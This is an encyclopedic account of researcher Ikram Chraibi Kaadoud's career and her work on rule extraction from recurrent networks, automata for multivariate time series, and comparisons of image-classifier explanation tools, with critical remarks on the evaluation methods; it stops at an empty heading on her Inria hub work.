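# Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud: career and work on explainable and trustworthy AI

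## Training in computing and cognitive science, and the question behind the thesis (to 2018)

Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud is a Bordeaux researcher in explainable AI (XAI), the study of how to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. From September 2023 she managed work on trustworthy AI at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. "Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. On Malt, a freelance marketplace, she lists the Inria post as ending in October 2025 and offers organisations advice on AI strategy and science communication.

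It is unclear whether she has left Inria. Her profile lists the same final month, October 2025, for a second post at the engineering school IMT Atlantique, and that may be just when she last updated the profile. An undated biography from IPIE, an international panel of researchers who study the information environment, lists her at both institutions.

### Degrees and posts

She holds a double master's degree in computer engineering and cognitive science. Her IPIE biography lists the degree without a school or year, and on Malt she lists only her doctorate and a 2017 summer school in deep learning at the Universidad de Deusto. An early paper from her doctoral years, *Implicit knowledge extraction and structuration from electrical diagrams*, circulated in 2016 and went to a conference in Arras in June 2017. She defended her thesis, *apprentissage de séquences et extraction de règles de réseaux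 récurrents* ("learning sequences and extracting rules from recurrent networks"), at Bordeaux on 2 March 2018. In the subtitle, she specifies an application to technical diagrams.

She lists no post for the eight months after her defence. From November 2018 to December 2020 she worked in the Bordeaux office of Onepoint, a consulting firm, as an industrial researcher and a consultant in AI and cognitive science. By her own account on Malt, the only source for these two years, she helped steer the research division, including recruiting two researchers and five doctoral students. She also applied her thesis question to programmers, training recurrent networks on sequences of Java code to extract the developers' expertise.

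In January 2021 she moved to IMT Atlantique in Brest to work on explanations for the users of complex systems. On Malt she describes herself as an external associate researcher there for the whole period up to October 2025, but in *Modeling Implicit Learning* (Chraibi Kaadoud, 2022), her slides for a March 2022 seminar at Télécom Paris, she calls herself a postdoctoral researcher. She probably held a postdoctoral contract first and kept a looser tie after joining Inria, since the two posts overlap from September 2023. At Inria she belonged to the Bordeaux centre's service for innovation transfer and partnerships. *Vers une IA digne de confiance dans l'expertise humaine et organisationnelle* (Chraibi Kaadoud and Chardron) lists her under both that service and Dihnamic, an EU-backed hub that helps manufacturers and public authorities in Nouvelle-Aquitaine adopt digital technology.

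She has also taught. Her IPIE biography mentions courses on ethics, bias and data ethics but names no institution. Only The Org, a website of company organisation charts, lists teaching posts at Bordeaux INP and the Université de Bordeaux, and it gives no dates. These posts are plausible but unconfirmed.

### Mnemosyne and Algo'Tech

The thesis abstract does not name a supervisor. The most likely candidates are Nicolas Rougier and Frédéric Alexandre, Chraibi Kaadoud's co-authors on the paper that grew out of the thesis. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (2019) lists Rougier as second author and Alexandre as corresponding author. These roles are consistent with supervision but do not show who formally directed the thesis.

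Both men list three affiliations in the paper: Inria's Bordeaux centre, the computer science laboratory LaBRI, and the Institut des Maladies Neurodégénératives, which studies neurodegenerative disease. Chraibi Kaadoud lists the first two. A later text by Chraibi Kaadoud and Alexandre, *Charte IA digne de confiance*, gives Alexandre's Inria team as Mnemosyne, short for "Mnemonic Synergy". Rougier also belongs to the team, which builds computational models of the brain's different memory systems and how they work together. Researchers in this field use neural networks both to learn from data and as rough models of how a memory might form.

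Alexandre's interest in extracting rules from such networks predated the thesis. In 2002 he and a colleague named Remm distinguished two kinds of methods. One infers rules from the behaviour of a working network, and the other extracts pieces of rules from its inner layers and then combines them. The thesis uses the second kind.

The industrial partner was Algo'Tech, a company in Bidart that makes software for electrical diagrams. In their acknowledgement, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues trace the work to a thesis with Inria and Algo'Tech. According to the seminar slides, Chraibi Kaadoud went through three real diagrams by hand, of 30, 31 and 86 pages, and drew up a grammar for the order in which electrical components follow one another, which Algo'Tech's experts then validated. The 2019 paper differs slightly, crediting the experts with designing the grammar as well as validating it.

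### What an expert can no longer put into words

The abstract of Chraibi Kaadoud's thesis begins with two kinds of memory. Semantic memory holds explicit knowledge, such as the concepts and categories a person uses to describe the world. Procedural memory, which she also calls "syntactic memory", holds learned rules and syntax. A person builds it up by seeing many sequences of objects whose order follows rules, and can later recognise or produce new sequences that follow the same rules.

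A person can produce such a sequence by recalling the rule and following it, or without thinking about the rule, because they have already learned the pattern through practice. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues give everyday examples. Someone who ranks students by comparing their marks can state the rule, whereas someone who types a long series of symbols with recurring runs gets faster at reaching the keys without noticing the repetition. Children acquire language in much the same way, by repetition and imitation. Psychologists use the term implicit learning for acquiring rules through practice without being able to state them.

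The thesis is about people who, over a career, go from following the rules of their trade deliberately to following them automatically. After enough repetition, they no longer think of the rules. Chraibi Kaadoud sees real gains in this, since the automatic process is faster and more robust and takes less mental effort. But experts who lose access to the rules are less able to explain them and less flexible when a case does not fit.

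This becomes a problem for a company when the expert has to explain the job or hand it on. A manual can cover the concepts of a trade but mostly not the expertise, because the expert would first have to put it into words. Asking more questions may not help much if the expert does not know the answer. The company still has the expert's output, and the thesis starts from the idea that if the rules shaped this work, perhaps someone can recover them from it.

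Electrical diagrams suit the attempt because their symbols and notation are largely standard. But according to *Implicit knowledge extraction and structuration from electrical diagrams*, no norm governs how to design and structure a diagram, so each company follows its own experience and know-how. The result is usually a PDF booklet, sometimes more than a hundred pages long, that doesn't state the know-how behind it. Chraibi Kaadoud also had a practical reason for choosing electrical diagrams, which is that electrical components combine in fewer ways than the steps of a more general planning problem such as navigation. She left navigation as a prospect for later.

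Psychologists study the implicit learning of sequences with two main kinds of task, and they disagree about what people learn. In a serial reaction time task, people reproduce sequences that contain hidden regularities while the experimenter measures how much they speed up. The underlying idea is that they learn to associate each symbol with the one that follows. In artificial grammar learning, people study strings generated by a small set of rules and then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. Here the idea is that they memorize something like the rules themselves. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues work mainly in the second tradition and take their test material from it. They use the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar first used in 1967 to study implicit learning in people.

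Chraibi Kaadoud notes in her slides that people who learn implicitly have no notion of positive and negative examples. An apprentice who looks through a firm's old diagrams, for example, sees only finished, acceptable work. This feature of implicit learning shaped the design of the whole project. The network in her experiments learns only from valid sequences, by predicting the next symbol from the ones before it.

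### The same problem in a neural network

An artificial neural network is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Data enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave as an answer at the output layer. Each unit adds up its inputs, using the weights to count some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. Training consists of running many examples through the network and adjusting the weights a little each time to make the answers less wrong, without anyone writing down a rule. A recurrent network, the type used in the thesis, also feeds the activity of its hidden layer back in at the next step, so that earlier parts of a sequence can affect the next prediction.

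For each input, the values of the network's hidden units form its hidden representation, which encodes what the network has learned from its data. In the 2019 experiments, this representation consists of eight numbers for each symbol in a sequence. The output layer can turn those numbers into a good prediction, but a person reading them cannot tell why the network favours one symbol over another.

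Much like the expert, the network performs the skill, but the rule behind it is not accessible. If the training examples come from experts who could not state their rules either, then, as Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues observe, the knowledge is hidden from everyone involved. Researchers who already know the grammar can check the extracted rules against it. When the grammar is unknown, they discover the rules through extraction and can only check them by experiment or by asking a specialist whether they look right.

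The analogy fails in one respect that the thesis depends on. Nobody can copy out the contents of an expert's procedural memory, but anyone with the network can record its hidden activity for every symbol of every sequence. The research question, as stated in a December 2019 poster also called *Modeling Implicit Learning*, is whether a researcher can analyse a recurrent network that has learned a skill from sequences of behaviour and write down the underlying knowledge as a graph or an automaton, that is, a diagram of states joined by labelled arrows. In the thesis she showed that this is possible for one kind of recurrent network, the Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), which can keep information over long sequences.

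Even a perfect extraction would yield the network's rules, which may not be the ones a person uses, because different sets of rules can generate the same sequences. An extracted automaton could therefore describe a company's diagrams correctly and still be a poor account of how the person who draws them thinks. This may hardly matter to a firm that wants to train a successor, but it matters more if the work is read as a model of human implicit learning, which is also how it is presented.

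### Interpretability and explainability

Chraibi Kaadoud distinguishes interpretability from explainability. She defines interpretability as the capacity to break down a model's inner mechanisms, whether or not a layperson could follow the result. Global interpretability covers the model's whole logic, for instance by approximating a complicated model with a simple linear one, while local interpretability covers the reasons for a single decision. Explainability means giving a particular audience details or reasons that make the model's functioning clear to them. For example, an engineer might find an automaton with forty states interpretable even if an electrician could learn nothing from it.

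Her definition of explainability became less demanding over time. The 2019 paper describes it as the "ultimate step", at which people fully understand the black box and can convey its functioning in understandable terms. The journal version, *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2021), keeps that wording. By the seminar of March 2022 she had adopted a definition from a 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues, which begins with the audience and requires only details or reasons that make the functioning clear or easy to understand. The later standard is easier to work with, because full understanding of a large network is rarely possible and people need reasons for its output anyway. Some continuity remained, since the 2019 paper already made explanation depend on its purpose, its context and the person who must decide.

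Other researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability differently. In her slides, she credits the wording on interpretability to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, but they define it as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, which is closer to what she calls explainability.

In both versions of the paper, an explanation requires an interpretable model, and the authors address only interpretability, the technical side. Neither "explanation" nor "interpretability" is among the thesis keywords, which are recurrent neural networks, technical diagrams, rule extraction, sequence learning and LSTM. The university registered the thesis in computer science, which is reasonable because its results are networks and automata, although its question came from the study of memory. On Malt, Chraibi Kaadoud now describes the degree as a doctorate in AI and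 cognitive sciences, with explainable and interpretable AI as its subject.

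## Reading rules out of a neural network (2017 to 2022)

Chraibi Kaadoud first tried to recover an electrical company's know-how directly from its documents. In the 2017 paper *Implicit knowledge extraction and structuration from electrical diagrams*, she, Rougier and Alexandre applied graph analysis, text analysis and clustering (grouping similar items) to raw PDF diagrams. This produced a structured view of any diagram from that company. The abstract mentions no neural network, but the paper already cites work by Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, who had looked for traces of a grammar inside small recurrent networks around 1990.

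The thesis took up that line of research with a method that records the hidden activity of a trained network, groups similar records and draws the groups as an automaton. The journal version of her paper with Rougier and Alexandre appeared in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in October 2021, although she cites it as a 2022 paper in her slides.

### Why an LSTM

In *apprentissage de séquences et extraction de règles de réseaux récurrents*, Chraibi Kaadoud compared two recurrent networks on the same artificial grammars. The older one, the Elman or "simple recurrent" network, keeps a copy of only its latest hidden activity in a small context layer. She and her colleagues explain that new activity then overwrites older activity. The network cannot form a stable representation of the rules when sequences are long or ambiguous.

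An LSTM adds memory cells, and gates that control them. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. In simplified form, a cell works like this:

memory now = (input gate × new input) + (forget gate × previous memory)

output now = output gate × memory now, after squeezing the memory into the range −1 to 1

If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, the cell keeps its value almost unchanged for as many steps as necessary. The network in the paper has four blocks of two cells, and the eight cell outputs form its hidden representation. It has only 424 weights, and everything ran on a MacBook Pro.

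*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gave some reason to doubt that anyone could extract an automaton from an LSTM this way. Wang and colleagues tried the approach on five kinds of recurrent network, using the Tomita grammars, seven small sets of rules for strings of 0s and 1s. Several of the more complicated networks, including the LSTM, failed on the hardest grammars. The researchers suspected that some of the information was in the gates, outside the layer they were recording.

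Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues responded by recording only each cell's output, since it already reflects everything the gates have done. This keeps the data small but may lose information. When an output gate is nearly closed, the cell's output is close to zero whatever the cell is storing, so two different memories can look the same in the recording. They leave the gates and the cells' internal memory for later study.

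### The Reber grammar and the training

The Reber grammar is a finite-state automaton with six states and seven letters (B, T, P, S, X, V and E). To generate a sequence, a program writes B, then repeatedly picks one of the two arrows leaving the current state at random and writes its letter until it reaches the last state, where it adds E. BTXSE and BPVVE are short examples. An S arrow loops back to the state it leaves, so BTSSSSSSSSSSSXSE is also valid. To check a sequence, the program starts at the first state and follows the arrow for each letter. The automaton accepts the sequence if there is always an arrow to follow and the path ends in a final state.

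A variant called the embedded Reber grammar puts a whole Reber sequence inside an outer sequence. If the outer sequence starts with BT, it must end with TE, as in BTBPVVETE, and if it starts with BP, it must end with PE. The network therefore has to retain the second letter through the inner sequence to predict the second-to-last letter. A third variant joins the sequences into an endless stream with no marked beginning or end.

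For each of the first two grammars, the authors trained a network on 200,000 valid sequences. At each step, the network receives one letter and estimates the probability of every possible next letter. The authors then ran ten tests, each with 20,000 new valid sequences and 130,000 random strings. The networks accepted over 99% of the valid sequences and rejected over 99% of the invalid ones. On the endless stream, the network predicted a million letters in a row without an error, but the authors report no automaton for that variant.

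### From hidden activity to an automaton

After training, the researchers feed the network valid sequences and save its eight output numbers at each step as a pattern. The k-means algorithm then sorts the patterns into *k* clusters, with *k* chosen in advance, so that the patterns within a cluster are as close together as possible. The researchers assume that the network is in roughly the same situation whenever its patterns are close, so each cluster can serve as one state of the automaton.

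In slides for her March 2022 seminar, Chraibi Kaadoud works through a small example. The network reads the symbols a, b, c, d and e, and k-means puts the five resulting patterns in clusters 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0.

| Step | Symbol | Cluster | Arrow added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | start → 0 |
| 1 | b | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| 2 | c | 2 | 1 → 2 |
| 3 | d | 2 | 2 → 2 (a loop) |
| 4 | e | 0 | 2 → 0 |

The first three patterns each belong to a new cluster, so each adds a state. The fourth stays in cluster 2 and becomes a loop, and the fifth leads back to an existing state. The finished diagram also allows sequences that were not in the data, such as a, b, c, d, d, e, which the loop makes possible. The automaton generalises by allowing these new sequences, but it can be wrong about them because the drawing procedure doesn't check whether the network would also allow them.

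The procedure adapts one that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. Chraibi Kaadoud added a separate start state, a count of how often each arrow occurs, and labels that combine the symbol with its position, such as a0 or b1. These labels show where in a sequence the network changed state, which helps explain a single prediction. Without the position numbers, the diagram is simpler and easier to compare with the original grammar.

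The last step before testing is to minimise the automaton by removing redundant states. If the same symbol leads from one state to several others, the method first converts the diagram into one where each symbol has a single destination from any given state. It then lists every pair of states and marks the pairs in which only one is a final state. Next it marks any pair from which the same symbol leads to an already marked pair, and repeats this until no more pairs can be marked. Finally, it merges the states in each unmarked pair, since they are equivalent.

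### Choosing the number of clusters

Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues got their worst results when they set the number of clusters to the number of states in the grammar, which is six for the Reber grammar and fourteen for the embedded version. They then used the silhouette coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 that is high when patterns are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters. On a sample of 5,000 patterns, the score peaked near 400 clusters for both grammars. Extraction with that many clusters took days or even weeks, compared with a few minutes with 50.

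The authors repeated the extraction ten times and measured what share of valid sequences the minimised automata accepted:

| Grammar | More than 50 clusters | More than 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Reber | 70 to 100% | 85 to 100% |
| Embedded Reber | 85 to 100% | 87 to 100% |

They summarise this as a fit of 80% in the worst case, but their range for the Reber grammar starts at 70%. They also claim that the eight numbers hold enough information for a "fully accurate" automaton, which matches only the top of the ranges.

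They also concede that a larger *k* has a drawback besides computing time, since "what is earned in accuracy is lost in generality". The 5,000 patterns come from only about 700 Reber sequences. With 400 clusters, each holds about a dozen patterns on average, and as the clusters get smaller, the automaton comes closer to merely recording the sequences it was built from. The researchers treat *k* as a setting to adjust to the level of detail a reader needs. This is reasonable for a diagram meant for people, but it gives a company that doesn't know its own grammar no clear rule for choosing *k*.

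### Testing on valid sequences only

An automaton captures a grammar if it accepts every valid sequence and rejects every invalid one. The percentages above measure only acceptance, so an automaton that accepted everything would get a perfect score. This method can easily produce one. If k-means put all the patterns in a single cluster, every arrow after the first would become a loop on one state, and the diagram would accept any mixture of the letters between B and E.

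A less extreme version of the problem matters more for the embedded grammar. If the clustering mixed up the states that follow an opening BT with those that follow an opening BP, the automaton would still accept BTBTXSETE, which is valid, but it would also accept BTBTXSEPE, which breaks the rule that the frame must end as it began. The authors take the acceptance of complete sequences as evidence that the automaton respects such long-range rules, but a test with no invalid sequences cannot show this. For the same reason, Chraibi Kaadoud overstated the result in her December 2019 poster when she wrote that the extracted automata "verified the same language as the original grammar".

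The journal version does not solve the problem. The validation procedure described in the text uses only valid sequences, although a figure caption mentions invalid ones too. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues say that they could not repeat the two-sided test of Wang and colleagues because their training data contained only positive examples. This is a weak reason, since they could have trained on valid sequences and still tested on invalid ones. They had already generated 130,000 random strings for each test of the network and could have run them through the automaton as well.

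Even that would have been a fairly easy test, because random strings such as BTPPPPPE, an example from her slides, usually break several rules at once. A string that differs from a valid one by a single letter is harder to detect.

The paper does not explain one pattern in the scores. Automata with few clusters accepted the fewest valid sequences, although in principle they should accept the most. Every recorded sequence leaves a complete path in the diagram, however many clusters there are, and merging clusters can only add more paths. The conversion or the testing procedure may have lost some of the paths.

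The paper also compares small extracted automata by eye with the matching parts of the grammar, in one case using 15 steps from repetitions of BPVVE and BTXSE. This comparison supports the idea that the network's hidden activity follows the grammar's structure, but it covers only a small part of the grammar.

Wang and colleagues used stricter measures. They tested their automata on valid and invalid strings and counted how often the extracted automaton was identical to the correct one. In one of the Tomita grammars, changing any single digit makes a valid string invalid or the reverse, so a slightly wrong automaton is easy to catch. Because the two teams used different grammars and tests, the Bordeaux results do not show that the method succeeded where the earlier one failed.

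Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav took a different approach in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, first circulated in 2017. Their algorithm queries the trained network about particular strings, proposes an automaton and then looks for strings on which the automaton and the network disagree. According to a page on this work from the Technion, an Israeli university, the automata sometimes revealed that a network had learned a slightly wrong language, which matched the training data but differed from the intended one on longer or rarer strings. A test on ordinary valid sequences could easily miss this. Wang and colleagues note that the method becomes extremely slow when the set of symbols is large.

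Researchers are still working on both difficulties. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents an algorithm that extracts automata from networks with very large or infinite sets of symbols. A PhD proposal from the French research network GdR IASIS (2026) concerns models that, like Chraibi Kaadoud's, learn from positive examples only. It describes the structure of the clusters inside recurrent networks as "still under investigation".

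### Electrical diagrams and Java code

The electrical case was closest to the original question. Chraibi Kaadoud drew up the grammar by hand, with 15 states and 25 arrows, and Algo'Tech's experts validated it. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues then extracted sequences of components by following the wiring in three diagrams of similar installations. They expanded these into 200,000 training and 20,000 test sequences, using experts' advice on which components were interchangeable.

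The network predicted the test sequences with over 99% accuracy. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues extracted an automaton with 25 symbols and 40 states from its hidden activity and asked the experts to judge it. They report that the experts found it meaningful and recognised in it much of their own knowledge of which components can connect to which. The researchers call this evaluation subjective and the experiment preliminary. They do not say how many experts took part or what questions the experts answered, and they give no acceptance rate for this automaton.

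The experts' approval is weaker evidence than it may seem. Their explicit knowledge of which components are interchangeable had helped to shape the training data, so it is not surprising that they recognised some of the output. If they were the same experts who validated the hand-drawn grammar, they may also have known which rules to look for. The experiment shows that the method can pass rules through a network and recover something that specialists can read. The thesis aimed to recover rules that the specialists were unable to state, and the experiment does not show that the method can do this.

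The automaton also rests on little data. It was built from the first 93 steps of the test, with 41 clusters, so each cluster holds little more than two patterns on average. The paper suggests that a single page could summarise a diagram of several hundred pages, but an automaton built from so few steps may mostly repeat the sequences it came from. The missing test on invalid sequences would also matter if an apprentice or a design tool used the automaton, because permitting a wrong connection could do more harm than leaving out a correct one.

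It is also unclear whether the method captured the personal habits of the engineers who drew the diagrams. In the results, the authors write that they had no opportunity to explore whether it could. In the discussion, they say that the extracted rules did include the engineers' habits, and cite the 2017 paper and the thesis. They may have seen signs of this in the earlier work, but the article's experiment does not test it.

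Chraibi Kaadoud's 2022 slides include another application, a minimised automaton extracted from sequences of Java code in a student project. It was probably part of the work on programmers' expertise that she did at Onepoint. The slides show the diagram and link to the student's manuscript, but they don't include a score or a programmer's opinion of the result.

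## Research on explanation at IMT Atlantique and after (2021 to 2024)

In Brest, Chraibi Kaadoud worked in DECIDE, a team at Lab-STICC, a laboratory shared by IMT Atlantique, other institutions in Brittany and the CNRS, the French national research centre. According to Lab-STICC's *DECIDE* page, the team builds tools for people making decisions from large and varied data, such as text, images and sensor readings. Some members extract knowledge from the data, while others study the quality of the combined information or help people choose between conflicting goals. The team also aims to justify its recommendations and make them readable and traceable, which is close to what Chraibi Kaadoud means by explainability.

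Her main collaborators there were Lina Fahed and Philippe Lenca. Fahed, an associate professor, looks for rules and patterns in time series and sequences of events, and Lab-STICC also lists explainable AI and bias detection among her interests. Lenca, a professor, headed the school's department for information science and social science. He had written about "human centered processes" in 2002 and, with two colleagues, about adapting sets of rules under cognitive constraints. The joint papers don't list individual contributions, but Fahed's experience fits the later work on time series, and Lenca had long been interested in the human side of such systems.

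### The 2021 review

Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and Lenca presented their first joint paper, *Explainable AI*, in August 2021 at a workshop held alongside IJCAI, a large AI conference. They looked for links between XAI and two other areas of research. The first is the study of knowledge, which includes discovering patterns in data and representing what is known, for example as rules or graphs. The second is representation learning, in which a neural network learns useful features from raw data.

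It is a narrative review of existing work and reports no new experiments. According to the abstract, the links between these areas are mostly implicit, and XAI researchers should draw more on past and recent work in both to make black boxes more transparent. The advice is sensible, but the abstract gives no evidence that following it leads to better explanations. Chraibi Kaadoud's thesis was already an example of such borrowing, since she turned a representation learned by an LSTM into a graph.

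In her March 2022 seminar, Chraibi Kaadoud reused a figure from the review showing low-level and high-level representations at different depths of a network. Each hidden layer has its own representation of the data, so an explanation based on a single layer may miss what happens in the others.

### Biases among the people who design AI

Chraibi Kaadoud also studied the people who build AI systems. She was the last author of *Evaluation of the sensitivity of cognitive biases* (Cazes, Franiatte et al., 2021). The team observed that most remedies for algorithmic bias are technical and neglect human factors, and wanted to know whether designers are aware that their own cognitive biases can affect what they produce.

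They chose three biases. Conformity bias is the tendency to go along with a group. Illusory correlation is seeing a link between unrelated things. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a developer with strong confirmation bias might stop testing a model as soon as the results look as expected.

In a preliminary experiment, the designers said they believed all three biases affected their decisions. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or describe the questions. The experiment recorded only what the designers believed, and a designer can admit to confirmation bias in general without noticing it in their current work. It also doesn't show that any bias ended up in a finished system.

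A follow-up with mostly the same senior authors moved from measuring awareness to trying to raise it. Bernault, Juan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Cognitive Biases in AI Project Development*, added measurement, presentation and normality biases to the original three. They mapped how the six biases can affect each stage of an AI project, and tested this mind map on AI professionals using interviews and a standard questionnaire on technology acceptance. Most participants said the map made them more aware of biases in their work. They also expected it to improve their decisions, and planned to use it for tasks such as training new employees. The abstract reports no comparison of decisions made with and without the map.

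### A power station as an automaton

In 2022 Chraibi Kaadoud returned to automata, this time without a neural network. The researcher's publication list includes a French paper from June, an English paper from October and a poster from November. The English paper, *Automata-based Explainable Representation for a Complex System of Multivariate Times Series*, written with Fahed and colleagues, describes XR-CSB, a method for showing how a system with many sensors behaves over time.

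The data came from a thermal power station with five boilers. Its 377 sensors each recorded a value every ten minutes for three years, and the paper covers the 92 sensors of one boiler. The sensors give continuous measurements, such as tons of steam per hour, but an automaton needs a limited number of separate states, so the researchers converted the measurements into states.

They first put all the sensors on a common scale, since tons per hour and degrees are not comparable:

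scaled reading = (reading − the sensor's mean) / the sensor's standard deviation

They then treat all the readings from one moment as a single point, with one coordinate per sensor. As in the thesis, k-means sorts these points into clusters, and each cluster becomes a state. They call this "vertical clustering". Most earlier methods compare the whole history of one sensor with that of another, which can show that two sensors behave alike but not what the whole system was doing at a given time.

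A made-up example with two sensors and two clusters shows the result:

| Time | Steam flow (scaled) | Temperature (scaled) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 10:10 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 10:20 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10:30 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The automaton for this example would have a loop on state 0, an arrow to state 1 and an arrow back. Such a diagram shows which changes occur but not when, so they also "unfold" it into a timeline of state 0 for two readings, state 1 for one, then state 0 again.

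The paper describes averaging the scaled values when there is more than one sensor, but the reason is unclear. Clustering these averages would make the method much less useful. A moment with high flow and low temperature (1, −1) and one with the reverse (−1, 1) are far apart as points, but both average zero. Elsewhere the paper describes clustering the full set of readings, so the average may serve another purpose, but the paper does not specify one.

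The method took about two seconds to form 100 clusters from 24 hours of data from 92 sensors, and about 20 minutes to form seven clusters from more than two years of data. The silhouette score can help choose the number of clusters, as in the thesis, but here the researchers decided on the number with domain experts.

Thirteen employees of two IT companies answered a questionnaire designed to test whether people could understand the diagrams. Six worked with data from the power station. The other seven built websites and data-management tools and had no experience with complex systems. All 13 judged four versions: the plain automaton, a timeline with durations in numbers, a timeline with figures for how fast the readings were changing, and a timeline of coloured rectangles whose size showed the duration.

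The first group liked the coloured rectangles best and suggested combining them with the numerical durations, but found the plain automaton unconvincing. The second group preferred the version with the extra figures and liked the plain automaton less as the number of states grew. Respondents in both companies put the limit for an understandable graph at between five and ten states. Specialists had found the automaton that Chraibi Kaadoud extracted for the electrical diagrams meaningful, but its forty states would have been far too many for these readers.

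Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues conclude that the method works for both experts and newcomers, but 13 people are a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Most of the "experts" were also data scientists, and none was a technician who ran the boilers. The researchers define a representation as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in a sensor would change the system's state. The questionnaire didn't test this. It asked which diagrams people found representative and useful. The technicians' reports, written every eight hours, could provide a stronger check. The researchers used them to validate results afterwards and planned to automate the comparison, but they don't say how often the states matched the reports.

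### Three tools, four models and one cat

By 2024 Chraibi Kaadoud was at Inria, and she turned to explanations of image classifiers with M. Colin of Cali Intelligences. Their study appeared in the proceedings *Conférence Nationale d'Intelligence Artificielle Année 2024* (Adam, Guyet and colleagues, 2024). They questioned the common assumption that explainable AI is the way to make people trust AI systems. They expected explanations of the same classification to be similar across models, and wanted to see what they could learn from the explanations about how each model represents an image.

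They compared three convolutional networks (ResNet50, VGG16 and InceptionV3) with a vision transformer (ViT). A convolutional network passes small filters over an image to detect features, then repeatedly compresses the result. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and calculates how much weight each patch should give to every other patch.

All four models had already been trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. Colin and Chraibi Kaadoud trained them further on photographs of cats and dogs, using 753 images for training, 273 for validation and 348 for testing. Each model went through the training images ten times.

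| Model | Test accuracy | Training time (minutes) | Time to best validation accuracy (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.99 | 300 | 45 |
| ResNet50 | 0.98 | 20 | 10 |
| VGG16 | about 0.97 | 60 | 30 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.56 | 14 | 11.2 |

The figure for VGG16 is an inference, because the paper gives only its differences from the other two models, 0.02 for ResNet50 and 0.01 for ViT. As printed, these would give VGG16 a perfect score, but it mistook nine cats for dogs. The authors probably swapped the two numbers, which would make the VGG16 figure 0.97.

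The authors then applied three explanation tools:

- LIME divides an image into patches of similar colour, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. It then highlights the patches that mattered most.
- SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory to give each part of the image a share of the credit for the prediction, positive or negative.
- Grad-CAM measures how strongly the units in a late layer of the network affect the score for a class, and turns this into a heat map over the image.

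The comparison centres on one photograph of a cat and a food tin. ViT, ResNet50 and VGG16 classified the cat correctly, but InceptionV3 labelled it a dog. The researchers could not run SHAP on ViT because it needed more memory than they had.

With LIME, they measured the overlap between the highlighted areas using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. The masks for ResNet50 and VGG16 were identical (a score of 1.0), and each scored about 0.577 against ViT's. All three models relied on the left ear and part of the muzzle. The areas that counted against "cat" did not overlap.

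The explanations differed more when the tools were applied to the same model. For ResNet50, LIME showed the left ear as evidence for "cat", while SHAP showed it as evidence against. SHAP also gave the tin a role in the prediction, whereas LIME gave it none and Grad-CAM associated it with "dog". All the tools showed the cat's face as important to the models that classified the cat correctly.

LIME's explanation also sometimes changed when Colin and Chraibi Kaadoud ran it again with the same image and settings. They don't say how often or by how much, or explain how this fits with their finding that ResNet50 and VGG16 had identical masks on every image they tested. They may have used the same random variations for both models, but without repeated measurements it is hard to know how reliable the overlap scores are.

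InceptionV3 had barely learned the task, so its errors show little about how a good model makes mistakes. Its accuracy was 0.56, while guessing between the two equally common classes would give 0.5. The authors suspect that ten rounds of training were not enough, and suggest studying an error by a more accurate model.

### When an explanation only looks right

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explain models that have already been trained. The main objection to such tools is that an explanation can seem plausible without reflecting how the model made its decision. People expect a classifier to recognise a cat from the part of the image that shows the cat, so they are likely to believe a heat map that covers that part.

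Colin and Chraibi Kaadoud come close to this mistake themselves. Grad-CAM's map for ViT covered the whole cat fairly precisely, and they suggest that one could consider it more accurate because it is more "complete". But if ViT had relied mostly on an ear, the complete map would be misleading. A better test would be to hide the highlighted areas and see whether the prediction changes more than when other areas of the same size are hidden, but they report no such test.

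These models are still hard to explain. In a series of articles for the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) describe explaining AI systems as a problem "renewed by the success of deep learning algorithms". One article covers the techniques and another covers the sociology of the field.

Chraibi Kaadoud answers the objection most directly by applying several tools to the same prediction. This is useful as a warning, because a user who saw only LIME's mask would not know that SHAP gives the opposite result for the ear. But the comparison doesn't show which tool is right. Even when LIME and SHAP agree, they may both be wrong, because each approximates the model around a single image and they could make similar errors.

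The power-station method largely avoids the problem because its diagram shows the groups that k-means found, so there is no hidden model to misrepresent. This works only because the task is to summarise what the boiler did, and the method would not explain why a vision transformer recognises a cat. The thesis method deals with a trained network, but its automaton can still differ from the network.

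Colin and Chraibi Kaadoud propose combining these tools with ablation, which means removing parts of a model to see what changes. They also want to study medical diagnosis and ask people in different professions to evaluate explanations. Ablation seems the more promising answer to the objection because it tests the model. Questionnaires can show which explanations people understand and prefer, but people may well prefer an explanation that is wrong.

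## Trustworthy AI at Inria: the Dihnamic charter and work for the public (2022 to 2026)

At Inria, Chraibi Kaadoud turned from explaining individual models to helping organisations decide how to use them. Her post was part of Dihnamic (Digital Innovation Hub for Nouvelle-Aquitaine Manufacturing Industry Community), one of 16 French hubs that the European Commission selected to spread digital technology among companies and public authorities.

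### The hub and its results

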